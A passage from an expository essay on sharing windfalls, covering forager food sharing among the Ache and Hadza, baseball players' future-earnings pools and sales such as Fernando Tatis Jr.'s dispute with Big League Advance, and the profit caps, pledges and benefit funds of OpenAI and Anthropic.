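This is strong evidence against the idea that the Meriam share turtle to be repaid in turtle. But about 84 households caught fewer than two turtles each on average, so some repayments may have fallen outside the year. The Meriam also buy much of their food from shops, so an unlucky turtle hunter does not go hungry and needs insurance less than an Ache hunter in the forest does.

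### Taking, display and kinship

If hunters don't share as insurance, they may share because keeping all the meat isn't worth a fight. The anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones called this tolerated theft, although "tolerated taking" is more accurate because his model doesn't assume that the meat belonged to the hunter. Suppose a hunter has 100 units of meat and his neighbour has none. With square-root utility, the second 50 units add only 2.93 to the hunter's utility but would add 7.07 to the neighbour's. The neighbour will therefore fight harder for them, and the hunter does better to let them go.

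Tolerated taking explains why foragers share large animals more than small ones, and why people who never hunt still eat. It also predicts roughly equal shares, which the Ache figures for meat and honey support. Kaplan and Hill objected that if force decided who got meat, the strongest men would take most of it, whereas children, old people and even absent people receive shares. Hawkes answered that weapons make everyone dangerous, and that refusing a hungry neighbour also brings anger and ill will. Ethnographers often hear people ask for food on the grounds that they have none, without mentioning what they had given before.

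Tolerated taking does not explain why anyone would hunt large animals, since other people will eat most of the meat. Hawkes proposed that men hunt to gain attention. People prefer to live near someone who often brings in meat, and they listen to him and side with him in disputes. He may also attract more mates. She cited Kaplan and Hill's finding that better Ache hunters tended to have more reproductive success. O'Connell, Hawkes and Blurton Jones (2025) use the Hadza evidence in *Targeting the Hunting Hypothesis* to argue that ancestral men did not hunt big game mainly to feed their own wives and children.

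Display is harder to test than the other explanations. As Gurven, Hill and Kaplan point out, it does not predict whether shares will be equal or gifts will balance, so any result is consistent with it.

People also have an evolutionary reason to feed their relatives, who carry many of the same genes. If kinship were the main cause of sharing, close relatives should receive more than others. On the Ache trips, however, sharing was too broad for kinship to explain most of it. *Why Do Foragers Share and Sharers Forage?* (Gurven, Hill and Jakugi, 2004) reports that over about two weeks each family gave some food to every other family in 97 per cent of cases. Kinship is also hard to separate from insurance, because relatives may be the people most likely to repay.

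Both sides accept that foragers share large, unpredictable foods more widely than small, reliable ones, that sharing evens out what people eat, and that good hunters often give away more meat than they get back. They disagree about whether hunters share because they expect a return, and about whether people who could contribute but don't will eventually lose their place. Evidence that sharing steadies the food supply cannot settle this, because sharing driven by taking, display or kinship would steady it too. Several motives may operate in the same camp, and Gurven, who defends repayment as an important cause, accepts that taking or display may explain some sharing.

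### A game in which people could take

Most experiments on generosity give one person some money or food and ask how much they will give to someone else. But Hadza people often get food by asking for it or taking it. The anthropologist Kristopher Smith and his colleagues therefore designed a game that allowed both, and published the results in *PNAS Nexus* (Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes et al., 2026).

*Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers* (Dolan, 2026) describes a game that 117 Hadza adults played in private in 2019. Each player saw their own photograph and a face-down photograph of an unidentified person from the same camp. A coin toss decided which of the two started with eight tokens and which with four. The player could then give tokens, take them or leave them alone. Each token was worth a dried banana chip.

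Of the players who started with eight tokens, 41 per cent gave some away and 30 per cent took more. Of those who started with four, 59 per cent took tokens, and many took more than they needed for equal shares. The most common choice overall, made more than 21 per cent of the time, was to leave the other person with nothing, according to Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*.

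The results came close to real Hadza sharing only when the person with less could take from the person with more. Smith and colleagues concluded that wide sharing doesn't require people to privately prefer fairness, because demands from those who have less, or rules that others uphold, could maintain it. This fits tolerated taking better than spontaneous generosity.

The game's implications for insurance are less clear. Players chose anonymously, whereas everyone in a real camp can see the meat, so the game left out the threat of future exclusion that can make sharing self-enforcing. The game therefore suggests that Hadza sharing depends on pressure from other people, but it doesn't show whether that pressure comes from hungry neighbours or from the prospect of future shares.

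Stibbard-Hawkes, one of the researchers, told Dolan that Hadza people do share their food widely, but that they often have to press for a fair share, which can cause complaints and friction. He rejects news reports that Hadza equality is a myth.

### Rules that weaken the hunter's claim

Many foragers have customs that make it harder for a hunter to treat an animal he has killed as his own. Among the !Kung, the meat of a large animal belongs at first to the owner of the arrow that killed it, who must hand it out. Hunters often use arrows that others have lent or given them, so the owner may be someone who stayed in camp. This is almost the reverse of the Bunker Hill case, in which Kellogg used another man's name to keep a find from his backers. The arrow's owner is known before the hunt, so a successful hunter cannot claim the meat by arguing afterwards that his skill mattered most.

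The rule affects who distributes the meat more than who eats it, because the owner is also expected to share. But it spreads the credit and lets poor hunters take a turn at giving. This makes it harder for one successful man to use meat to gain power over others.

The Ache believed that a good hunter who ate his own kill would lose his ability to hunt. A hunter who avoided eating his own kills depended on other men for meat even when he was successful, so he had an interest in keeping the sharing going. By 1998, Ache hunters no longer consistently followed this practice.

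Sharing customs can differ between camps of the same people. Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* describes experiments in which Hadza who moved between camps changed how many honey-filled straws they put into a common pot to match the group they were living with. A fixed personal taste for generosity would not produce that pattern. Ringen and colleagues (2019) suggest that large-scale sharing may depend on such norms and on people who enforce them.

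A long history of sharing lucky finds might also have shaped how people think about luck. In *Social sharing and risk reduction* (2002), the psychologist Tatsuya Kameda and his colleagues developed this idea from Kaplan and Hill's work. They proposed that people use a simple mental rule by which uncertain gains, unlike dependable ones, prompt them to share. In their studies, Japanese and American students were more willing to share windfall money than money they had earned through steady effort.

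If this holds more widely, winners who attribute a gain to luck will share it more readily than those who think they earned it. But the effect seems too weak to guarantee equal shares. Most of the Hadza players who started with eight tokens gave nothing away, even though they owed their advantage entirely to a coin toss.

### When luck stops rotating

Mutual insurance depends on everyone having a reasonable chance of being the lucky one. Suppose two hunters, whose luck is independent, split their catches equally. One kills an animal worth 100 on 40 per cent of days. If utility is the square root of the value of the food he receives, he averages 4 a day alone. Sharing with an equally good partner raises this to 4.99, but sharing with one who succeeds on only 10 per cent of days lowers it to 3.37. He gains only if his partner succeeds on at least 22 per cent of days, a little over half as often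 as he does.

Real differences can be much larger. Hawkes reports that some Ache families acquired up to six times as much food as others on the same trip, and that the same men ranked high from one year to the next. The best hunters still shared, although insurance with equal shares would have been a bad bargain for them. They must have gained something else, such as allies, mates, help when they were ill, or freedom from constant demands.

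Storage also weakens the case for sharing, as it did for the prospector who could bury his gold. A hunter who could preserve his meat and spread it over six days would reduce the variance of what he eats to 17 per cent of what it would otherwise be, the same reduction he would get by pooling with five neighbours whose luck was independent of his. Fresh meat spoils too quickly for this in a hot climate, but livestock and money can be stored.

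The Ache settlement at Arroyo Bandera shows part of this change. By 1998 its 117 residents got about 80 per cent of their calories from crops and only 11 per cent from meat. A family could usually harvest manioc or corn when it needed to, so its food supply depended much less on luck. If the Ache had shared food only as insurance, families should have given away much less of this food.

They gave away 87 per cent of what they acquired, compared with 80 per cent on forest trips. They even gave away 78 per cent of their crops and 75 per cent of the food they bought in shops. But an average item now reached only about three of the 23 other families that could have received some, whereas on the forest trips almost everybody had shared with everybody.

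This fits both sides' explanations. A family that wants to be repaid has good reason to choose a few reliable partners, especially among people who also help it clear fields and build houses. Tolerated taking could also become narrower, because the houses were about 100 metres apart and neighbours could not always see what a family had. Gurven, Hill and Kaplan discuss predictable food, a larger population and greater privacy as possible causes, but all three changed together when the Ache settled, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

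Findings from the settlement also complicate the older evidence from the forest. Gurven, Hill and Jakugi examined 753 foraging trips between 1995 and 1999 and found that families who shared food at the settlement were more likely to forage together. If this was already true in the early 1980s, some of the generosity Kaplan and Hill observed may reflect people's choice of companions, and a random group of Ache families might have shared less.

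Arroyo Bandera is a poor test of stored wealth, because families rarely kept most crops for more than a few days after harvest. The 2026 Hadza game gives some indication of how schooling, wage work and contact with markets may affect sharing. Players with more experience of life outside Hadza country were more willing to accept having fewer tokens than the other person. Stibbard-Hawkes called the effect modest, and people who seek outside work may have been different to begin with. But if shares stay equal because people with less demand more, inequality can grow without anyone becoming less generous. Smith told Spokane Public Radio's *Are people wired to be greedy or generous?* (2026) that this was the irony of the result, since people unwilling to take when they have less end up with more inequality.

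## Baseball players who share future pay

A baseball player gets only one career, unlike a Hadza hunter, who may fail one month and kill a giraffe the next. Most professionals in the United States start in the minor leagues, where Major League Baseball clubs train young players, and most never reach the majors. Associated Press (2019) reported that some minor leaguers earned $1,100 a month, and only during a three- or five-month season. By 2025 average pay had reached between $20,430 and $36,580 a year, according to *Big League Loan Sharks*, an article by the consumer advocacy group Protect Borrowers.

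The lowest major-league salary in 2024 was $740,000 and the average was about $4.5 million. Gilinsky and McCabe suggest in *Insuring Lenders Baseball Bet Leads To Major League Dispute* that even a very talented player close to the majors may have only a 10 per cent chance of making a lot of money. Sports Illustrated's *Most Minor Leaguers Won't Reach MLB, So Why Not Share the Risk?* (2018) reports that fewer than a quarter of first-round draft picks play more than three years in the majors. In 2002, clubs picked nine college pitchers in the sixth round. Only two lasted long enough to qualify for salary arbitration, which usually brings a large raise, and one of them, Pat Neshek, was on course to earn $44 million.

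A player with these odds will probably never earn a fortune, so he has the usual insurance motive for agreeing to share one if he does. He can join a pool with other players or sell a share of his future pay to an investor.

### A pool and a sale

Pando Pooling, a Californian company launched in 2017, organises pools of baseball players. Each member promises a fixed percentage of his major-league pay, starting once he has earned $1.6 million, which was roughly three seasons at the minimum salary. Nobody pays in more than $20 million. Pando keeps 10 per cent of the pool and the members divide the rest equally, according to *Making Things Possible*, by Pear VC, one of Pando's investors.

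Pando tries to match players with similar prospects, and every member of a pool must accept all the others. This gives players some protection against a poolmate who privately knows that his shoulder is failing. But forming a pool this way takes time. Benton Moss, a minor-league pitcher, signed up in the spring of 2018 and was still waiting for a pool in November.

Big League Advance, now called Big League Advantage, buys shares of players' future pay. Michael Schwimer, a former major-league pitcher, founded it in 2016. The company quotes each player a price for 1 per cent of his earnings, and he decides how many percentage points to sell. Salas (2025), in *Caught Looking! Using K Law to ꓘ Big League Advantage’s Unconscionable Contracts*, examined contracts made public through lawsuits. They ran for 25 years and covered pay from the major leagues in the United States, Japan and South Korea,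 as well as later earnings from coaching or sports broadcasting. The company also took 2.5 per cent of the player's endorsement income and a share of any stock options he received through baseball.

Cooley (2025), the company's law firm, says that players who never reach the majors owe nothing. The one exception in the contracts that Salas examined was that a player who retired within two years, for any reason other than injury, had to return the advance.

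The deal resembles a grubstake on a much larger scale. Big League Advance put $26 million into 77 players through its first fund. It expects to lose money on most of them, so a few stars have to cover the other players' advances and the investors' profit.

### What each contract would pay

Suppose ten players each pledge 10 per cent to a Pando pool and only one reaches the majors. The table assumes that Pando takes its fee from his contribution and that all ten, including him, share the rest.

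| Winner's career earnings | He pays in | Pando keeps | Each player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.6 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $5 million | $340,000 | $34,000 | $30,600 |
| $44 million | $4.24 million | $424,000 | $381,600 |
| $340 million | $20 million | $2 million | $1.8 million |

A player who earns as much as Neshek gives up less than a tenth of his income, and each of the others gets several years' worth of minor-league pay. The $20 million cap applies once the winner has earned about $200 million. The winner in the last row contributes less than 6 per cent of his earnings.

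In 2017, Fernando Tatis Jr. sold 10 per cent of his future pay to Big League Advance for $2 million. Four years later, the San Diego Padres signed him for $340 million. To compare that sale with a pool, suppose ten players each have an independent 10 per cent chance of a $340 million career and otherwise earn $100,000 in the minors. The last row uses the square-root utility function from the earlier examples, with money in millions of dollars.

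| | No agreement | Ten-player pool | Sale of 10 per cent for $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten players fail | $100,000 | $100,000 | $2.1 million |
| He fails and one other player succeeds | $100,000 | $1.9 million | $2.1 million |
| Only he succeeds | $340 million | $321.8 million | $308 million |
| Average cost to him | 0 | $200,000 | $1.4 million |
| Expected utility | 2.13 | 2.80 | 3.06 |

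Selling costs the player seven times as much as pooling on average, but with these numbers he is still better off selling. There is a 35 per cent chance that all ten players fail and the pool has nothing to share. The investor's cash is certain, and it arrives when he most needs it, before a pool could pay him anything.

But in this example the sale beats the pool only if the investor offers more than about $1.3 million. If the player has no pool to join, he gains from selling at any price above about $80,000, even though the investor would collect $3.4 million on average. A player can therefore have good reason to sign a contract that pays him a small fraction of what he is giving up.

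### Mejía's lawsuit

In 2016 Francisco Mejía, a Dominican catcher and leading prospect in Cleveland's minor-league system, signed three contracts with Big League Advance, receiving $360,000 for 10 per cent of his future pay. He sued in federal court in Delaware in February 2018, claiming that the terms and the company's conduct were unconscionable, which in law means so unfair that a court should refuse to enforce the deal.

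Mejía said he spoke only Spanish, had the equivalent of a ninth-grade education, and had needed money for his mother's medical treatment. He alleged that the lawyer who supposedly represented him was working for the company. Both sides agreed that no translator was present when he signed the second contract.

Mejía dropped the suit that August, before any judge had ruled on these claims. Crasnick (2018), in *Padres catcher Francisco Mejia drops lawsuit over earnings cut*, reported that he apologised, said he planned to honour the agreement, and agreed to pay part of the company's legal fees. In FanGraphs' *Michael Schwimer on Francisco Mejia and the Future for Big League Advance* (2018), Schwimer said that Mejía had withdrawn his claim voluntarily, and that the apology and the fees settled a counterclaim by the company. He also said the company had emails in which Mejía's lawyer negotiated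 its share of endorsements down from 6 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

If those emails are as Schwimer described them, they weaken the allegation about the lawyer, but they don't show that Mejía understood what he was signing. His apology is also poor evidence that the contract was fair, because the company had asked for it as part of a settlement.

Schwimer added that another player had called him in tears during the case, afraid that he would have to repay his advance if Mejía won. That player had already left baseball and spent some of the money finishing a degree. Schwimer told him he owed nothing.

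### Tatis stops paying

Tatis was an 18-year-old minor leaguer in the Dominican Republic when he signed in 2017, according to most reports. Field Level Media's *Padres' Fernando Tatis Jr. owes $3.74M in future earnings ruling* (2026) reports that he later praised the deal, saying the cash had let him hire a personal trainer. He reached the majors in 2019 and began paying. Because of his 2021 contract, he would owe the company $34 million over 14 years, plus a tenth of anything he earned from later contracts before the 25 years ran out.

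He stopped paying in 2024, and the company began arbitration that September, as the contract allowed. *San Diego Padres Right Fielder Loses Breach of Contract Arbitration* (Bell, 2025) reports that on 11 September 2025 the arbitrator ordered him to pay $3,230,837 in missed payments and $504,864 in interest, legal fees and costs, about $3.74 million in total. Refusing to pay therefore added about 16 per cent to his bill, not counting the cost of his own lawyers. He had as much as $34 million at stake, so even a small chance of escaping the contract could have justified that expense.

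Tatis sued Big League Advance in San Diego in June 2025. His complaint described a dinner at which Schwimer and his colleagues talked mainly about how quickly Tatis could get the money. Front Office Sports' *Tatis Sues Big League Advance for ‘Predatory’ Future Earnings Deal* (2025) quotes the complaint's allegations of a "rushed signing process" and inadequate legal advice arranged by the company.

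His main legal argument is that the advance was a loan and that the company had no licence to lend in California, which would make the contract void under the state's consumer-lending law. This argument does not depend on what happened at dinner. He also alleges that the company did not properly disclose that the cost amounted to 90 per cent annual interest during certain periods.

The company replies that it made an investment, because a player who doesn't reach the majors owes nothing. It also says Tatis accepted arbitration, had experienced lawyers, and didn't claim during the arbitration that the contract was illegal. His lawyer, Maurice Mitts, says Tatis's side did raise the point in its filings.

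On 22 May 2026 Judge Judy Bae ruled for the company. She held that Tatis had lost his right to have a court review the contract's legality because he had not challenged it before arbitration began. She did not decide whether the contract was lawful. Front Office Sports' *Padres Star Fernando Tatis on Hook for Millions After Legal Setback* (2026) reports that she did agree with him that California law applied, since he had made most of his payments while playing in San Diego. His lawyers say she also treated the advance as a loan.

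Mitts said he would probably appeal, according to Courthouse News' *Tatís strikes out in fight against contract signed as a teen*. No appeal decision appears to have been published by early December 2026.

### Was it a fair price?

*Chalk Talk*, the law firm Venable's advice to the industry, explains that whether such a deal counts as a loan depends partly on who bears the risk. An investor who gets nothing if the player fails looks more like a shareholder than a lender. This distinction favours the company, though some states have begun to regulate similar contracts as consumer credit.

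Salas argues that Delaware courts should strike down the contracts. He imagines a player who sells 10 per cent of his future pay for $200,000 and later earns $30 million, so the company collects fifteen times what it paid. The example leaves out the players who fail. If the company had paid $2 million to each of ten prospects and just one had signed a contract like Tatis's, it would have spent $20 million to collect $34 million by 2034, a return of only about 5 per cent a year.

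Protect Borrowers reports that Schwimer and the company's investors told an HBO programme that they expected much more, at least 30 per cent a year for 20 years. If their forecasts were realistic, the company was paying players much less than it thought their future earnings were worth. It also had statistical models that the players lacked, and at least half of its clients came from poor Latin American countries. An American high-school player can threaten to go to college instead of turning professional, which helps him get a bigger signing bonus. Most Latin American players can't, so they have less money when an investor approaches them.

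Delaware's legislature passed a bill in 2019 that would have limited these contracts to 15 per cent of an athlete's income and ended them when his playing career ended, but the governor never signed it. Schwimer said limiting the company's return to some multiple of the advance could ruin the business, which is plausible for a company that relies on a few huge winners. A pool can cap contributions more easily because it has paid no advances to recover, so a lower cap only means that the other members receive less.

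### Whether a winner would rather pay his friends

Pando had more than 200 baseball players by April 2019, but there seems to be no public evidence that any of them has paid into a pool after reaching the majors, or refused to. In late 2018 the company expected large payments from baseball to be years away. Members who pay as promised also have little reason to announce it, so the lack of public evidence doesn't mean that the pools have failed.

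The record for Big League Advance is fuller but overrepresents disputes. The company says it has signed more than 700 athletes, and most players who owe it money have presumably paid without making news. Besides Tatis and Mejía, it has sued the outfielders Mark Zagunis and Franmil Reyes over missed payments, according to Salas and to Associated Press' *Padres star Tatis sues Big League Advance*. Zagunis, who had sold 14 per cent of his earnings for $206,661, stopped paying without having become a superstar.

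Winners might resent a pool less than they would an investor, though this is conjecture. In a pool, everyone makes the same promise, and any member could have been the one who needed help. The winner also chose his poolmates and may have shared an apartment with them. The men of the California Association resented paying half their earnings to investors who had stayed at home, and Tatis made a similar complaint about a company that profits from young players. According to IPS News' *Can a startup repair the winner-takes-all talent economy?*, one of Pando's founders said the cooperative feel of a pool helped persuade people to join, but they pay nothing when they join.

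But a pool's only winner might be more resentful than Tatis, particularly if he thought a poolmate had stopped trying. Big League Advance gave Tatis $2 million when he needed it, whereas the winner would be handing over millions in return for promises that had turned out to be worthless. He would, however, find it harder to argue that the deal was an illegal loan, because nobody had lent him anything.

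## What AI companies promised in advance

When Tatis sold a tenth of his future pay, the contract put no limit on the total the buyer could collect. OpenAI limited what its investors could collect when it began taking their money in 2019. It had started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It expected to spend billions of dollars on computing, so it created a company, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes.

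OpenAI negotiated a cap on returns with each investor in advance. For the first round, the cap was 100 times the investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. TechCrunch pointed out that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after that investment had generated $1 billion, so some people thought the returns were limited in name only.

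A high cap can be reasonable when success is unlikely. An investor with a one-in-a-hundred chance of earning 100 times his money, and otherwise nothing, only breaks even on average. Once the chance rises to one in five, he breaks even with a cap of five times his money. OpenAI accordingly expected to offer lower caps in later rounds.

The board was supposed to protect the nonprofit's claim. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on payouts or other matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

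OpenAI made this agreement in 2019, when it had no commercial product and nobody knew which laboratory would lead. But it promised the excess profits to its own parent organisation, which could also agree to change the terms. The Windfall Clause, proposed a year later, would have AI companies in general promise to give away part of any extreme profits.

### From caps to ordinary shares

Critics worried early on that OpenAI might raise its profit caps. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) asked, "How do we know the 100x figure won't change to 1000x later on?" The caps fell at first, reaching single-digit multiples by 2021, according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. The post also cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged.

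A cap growing at that rate doubles in about four years and grows tenfold in about thirteen. If the reports were right, a first-round investor's cap would have reached Irpan's 1,000 times in the late 2030s, and the nonprofit would have received nothing from an investor whose returns stayed below the rising cap.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation also received a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. On that page, OpenAI calls the possible addition "significant" but gives no number.

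Microsoft, the largest outside investor, ended up with 27 per cent of OpenAI. Fahrutdinov, writing on an investor website, puts that stake at $135 billion in October 2025, about ten times the $13 billion Microsoft had invested since 2019. So when OpenAI removed the limits on investors' returns, Microsoft's stake was already worth more than the $92 billion it had aimed to make.

Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, argued in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company's new structure was simpler and gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation could start by committing $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI. Under the caps, it would have had to wait until investors had received their maximum.

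Sam Altman, the chief executive, had offered another reason in a letter to employees that May. He wrote that capped profits had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. This is an odd argument for removing the caps altogether, because they matter when one company does dominate, even if Altman now thought that less likely. If none does, the caps may never bind, and keeping them costs investors little.

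OpenAI also needed capital, and investors had made their funding conditional on the restructuring. SoftBank, for example, could have reduced its planned investment if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025. Without that money, OpenAI might have fallen behind and never made excess profits, which would have left the nonprofit's claim on them worthless.

Critics mainly objected that the nonprofit gave up its claim to the largest gains just as those gains were becoming easier to imagine. In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees and legal scholars published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring OpenAI then planned.

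In the United States, a state attorney general can go to court to protect a charity's assets, because the members of the public it is meant to serve generally can't. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so it needed to avoid a challenge from either state's attorney general. Its original plan would have ended the nonprofit's control over the company, but OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after discussions with both attorneys general.

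Taylor describes nearly a year of "constructive dialogue" that led to several changes. Neither attorney general sued. Both attached conditions, including that the Foundation keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, but they did not make OpenAI restore the caps. The Foundation's independence is limited because most of its directors also sit on the company's board. When the deal closed, one director served only on the Foundation's board, and a second was to do so within a year.

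OpenAI's profit cap was renegotiated before the nonprofit had received any excess profit under it, as far as anyone outside the company knows. Countries likewise rewrote the seabed treaty before there was any gain to divide. In OpenAI's case, though, a public official with the power to sue was watching over the nonprofit, which gave up its claim to the excess.

### When a cap is worth more than a fixed share

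Whether the nonprofit got a good price depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Let V be everything that investors, employees and the nonprofit will ever receive from the company, and K the most that the caps allow investors and employees to take. Under the caps the nonprofit gets V − K if V is larger than K, and nothing otherwise. With a fixed share s, it gets sV. The cap is better for it when

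V − K > sV, or equivalently V > K / (1 − s)

With a share of 26 per cent, V must be more than about 1.35 times K. OpenAI has never published a total for K, so the $500 billion used in the table is an assumption.

| Total value | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 0 | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | 0 | $130 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
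| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that OpenAI will be worth $300 billion and a 10 per cent chance that it will be worth $5 trillion. The nonprofit would then get an average of $450 billion under the caps and about $200 billion under the fixed share. But nine times out of ten, it would get nothing under the caps. A foundation that wants to spend money on making AI safer before anyone knows the outcome can sensibly prefer the fixed share, although critics are right that it is worth less than half as much on average in this example.

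Fundraising also moves the break-even point. Every dollar that OpenAI raises under a cap of five times adds five dollars to what investors can receive before the nonprofit does. Raising $100 billion on those terms would add $500 billion to K, and the company would have to be worth about $1.35 trillion before the nonprofit received more under the caps than from a 26 per cent share. Selling new shares also reduces the Foundation's percentage, but the effect is smaller. If new investors buy a tenth of the company, the Foundation's share falls from 26 per cent to 23.4.

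The warrant restores some of the lost upside. The value of the Foundation's stake implied that the whole company was worth $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would make it worth $5 trillion, leaving aside new shares. The Foundation would have to own 90 per cent of the company to match the $4.5 trillion in the table's last row, so the warrant would have to add 64 percentage points to its stake.

On the other hand, an investor who has reached a cap gains nothing from further growth and so has a strong reason to press for new terms, whereas a shareholder with 27 per cent loses nothing when the Foundation's 26 per cent becomes more valuable. The other owners therefore have much less reason to fight a fixed share than a cap, though the fixed share offers the public a smaller windfall.

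### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also provided for an enormous success. In July 2019, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI (Fortune, 2019). OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have no right to license the systems that qualified. The carmakers' patent pool had made a similar exception for revolutionary inventions.

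But the carmakers left that decision to independent arbitrators, whereas OpenAI's board would have made a decision from which its own company stood to gain a great deal. The definition of AGI was also vague enough to make a dispute likely. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately tied it to systems capable of producing about $100 billion in profit.

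Microsoft could bargain because OpenAI needed its consent to restructure. Under the terms announced in October 2025, OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to confirm it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel confirmed AGI.

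OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract again in April 2026 and removed the remaining link between AGI and payment. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a maximum total, regardless of what its technology achieves. Particle.news' *Microsoft and OpenAI Set Reported $38 Billion Cap on Revenue Sharing* adds that Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI can offer its products on any company's cloud.

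Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026) takes the $38 billion figure from The Information, which cited one person with knowledge of the deal. According to Fahrutdinov, The Information estimated that the cap will save OpenAI about $97 billion by 2030. Together the figures imply that OpenAI would have paid about $135 billion without the cap, which therefore reduces its payments by more than 70 per cent.

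Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated before anyone had declared AGI, roughly trading one uncertainty for another. Microsoft no longer has to fear that a declaration by OpenAI's board will end its rights, and OpenAI no longer owes Microsoft an uncapped share of its revenue. Microsoft still owns shares in OpenAI, so it will gain if OpenAI is hugely successful.

### Anthropic's pledges

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2021. The company never capped its investors' returns, but its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, set out the pledge in an essay in January 2026. He wrote there that he feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

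The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, four-fifths of the founders' shares were worth about $112 billion, and an average founder would give away $16 billion and keep $4 billion.

However, Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's investor filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. No charity could sue a founder who backed out. The founders also have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. A lockup that can last until November 2027 bars them from selling or giving away most of their shares, so outsiders will not be able to judge for some time whether they are keeping the promise.

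The company's share structure makes the pledge easier to keep, because the founders can pay the full 80 per cent without losing control of the company. They jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and each founder keeps a say in how to cast those votes as long as he or she retains 2 per cent of the ordinary shares held at the time of the listing.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a separate scheme. Anthropic matches the shares they pledge to charity one-for-one for newer staff and three-for-one for those who have been there longer. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock and that Anthropic's matching shares would be worth roughly $53 billion, at $95 a share. Some of this may reach charities slowly, because employees can put their shares into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline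 for paying out.

### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* announced a fund that would hold 5 per cent of the company's shares. The fund might make large donations to ordinary charities or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a registered charity, which gives it more freedom in how it gives. However, Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

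Anthropic transferred the shares, which carry no votes, before its stock market listing. A Japanese news report on the final prospectus, 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), reports that there were 846.8 million of them, worth about $70 billion at the listing price.

Each time the share price rises by half, starting from $83, the board may add up to another 2 per cent of the company to the fund. The price must close above the threshold on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days, and its average over the ten days before the transfer must also be above it.

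| Share price that must be passed | Multiple of the listing price | Most the fund could then hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% |
| $124.50 | 1.5 | 7% |
| $186.75 | 2.25 | 9% |
| $280.13 | 3.4 | 11% |
| $630.28 | 7.6 | 15% |

These percentages exclude any new shares that Anthropic might issue. If the company's value rises by half and the board makes the full addition, the fund goes from 5 per cent of the old value to 7 per cent of the new one, so it receives 11 per cent of the increase. Like the profit-sharing rates in the 1982 seabed treaty, the scheme takes a larger proportion from a larger success. OpenAI's caps would have taken nothing until very late, and then everything above the limit. Anthropic's steps start sooner and stay small, so shareholders have less to gain by resisting them.

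The board has approved the scheme, but it will decide on each addition when the time comes and doesn't have to make any. On 23 November the shares closed at $87.64, well below the first threshold.

### What the prospectus binds Anthropic to do

The transfer of the first 5 per cent is complete, so this promise is further along than most of those described here. But the shares have moved from the company to its own subsidiary, and the public receives nothing until someone decides to make a payout. Anthropic has announced no timetable for that.

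Three days after the October announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund. The final prospectus disclosed some of this. The board decides on payments until it approves rules for running the fund, and then four managers take over: Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; their co-founder Jack Clark; and Neil Buddy Shah. Shah chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that Anthropic created to protect its mission.

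Three of the fund's four managers are founders of the company whose money they will give away. Anthropic has said it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the fund, the founders' pledges and the employee scheme together dedicate about 20 per cent of its shares to the public good. The founders' pledges amount to about 8 per cent of the company, based on the share counts in its filings, so roughly two-fifths of that total depends on pledges that the founders can withdraw.

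Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that because the company is a public benefit corporation, its directors also have a legal duty to balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty permits generosity but does little to require it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors over this duty, so a displaced worker who hoped for money from the fund could not sue.

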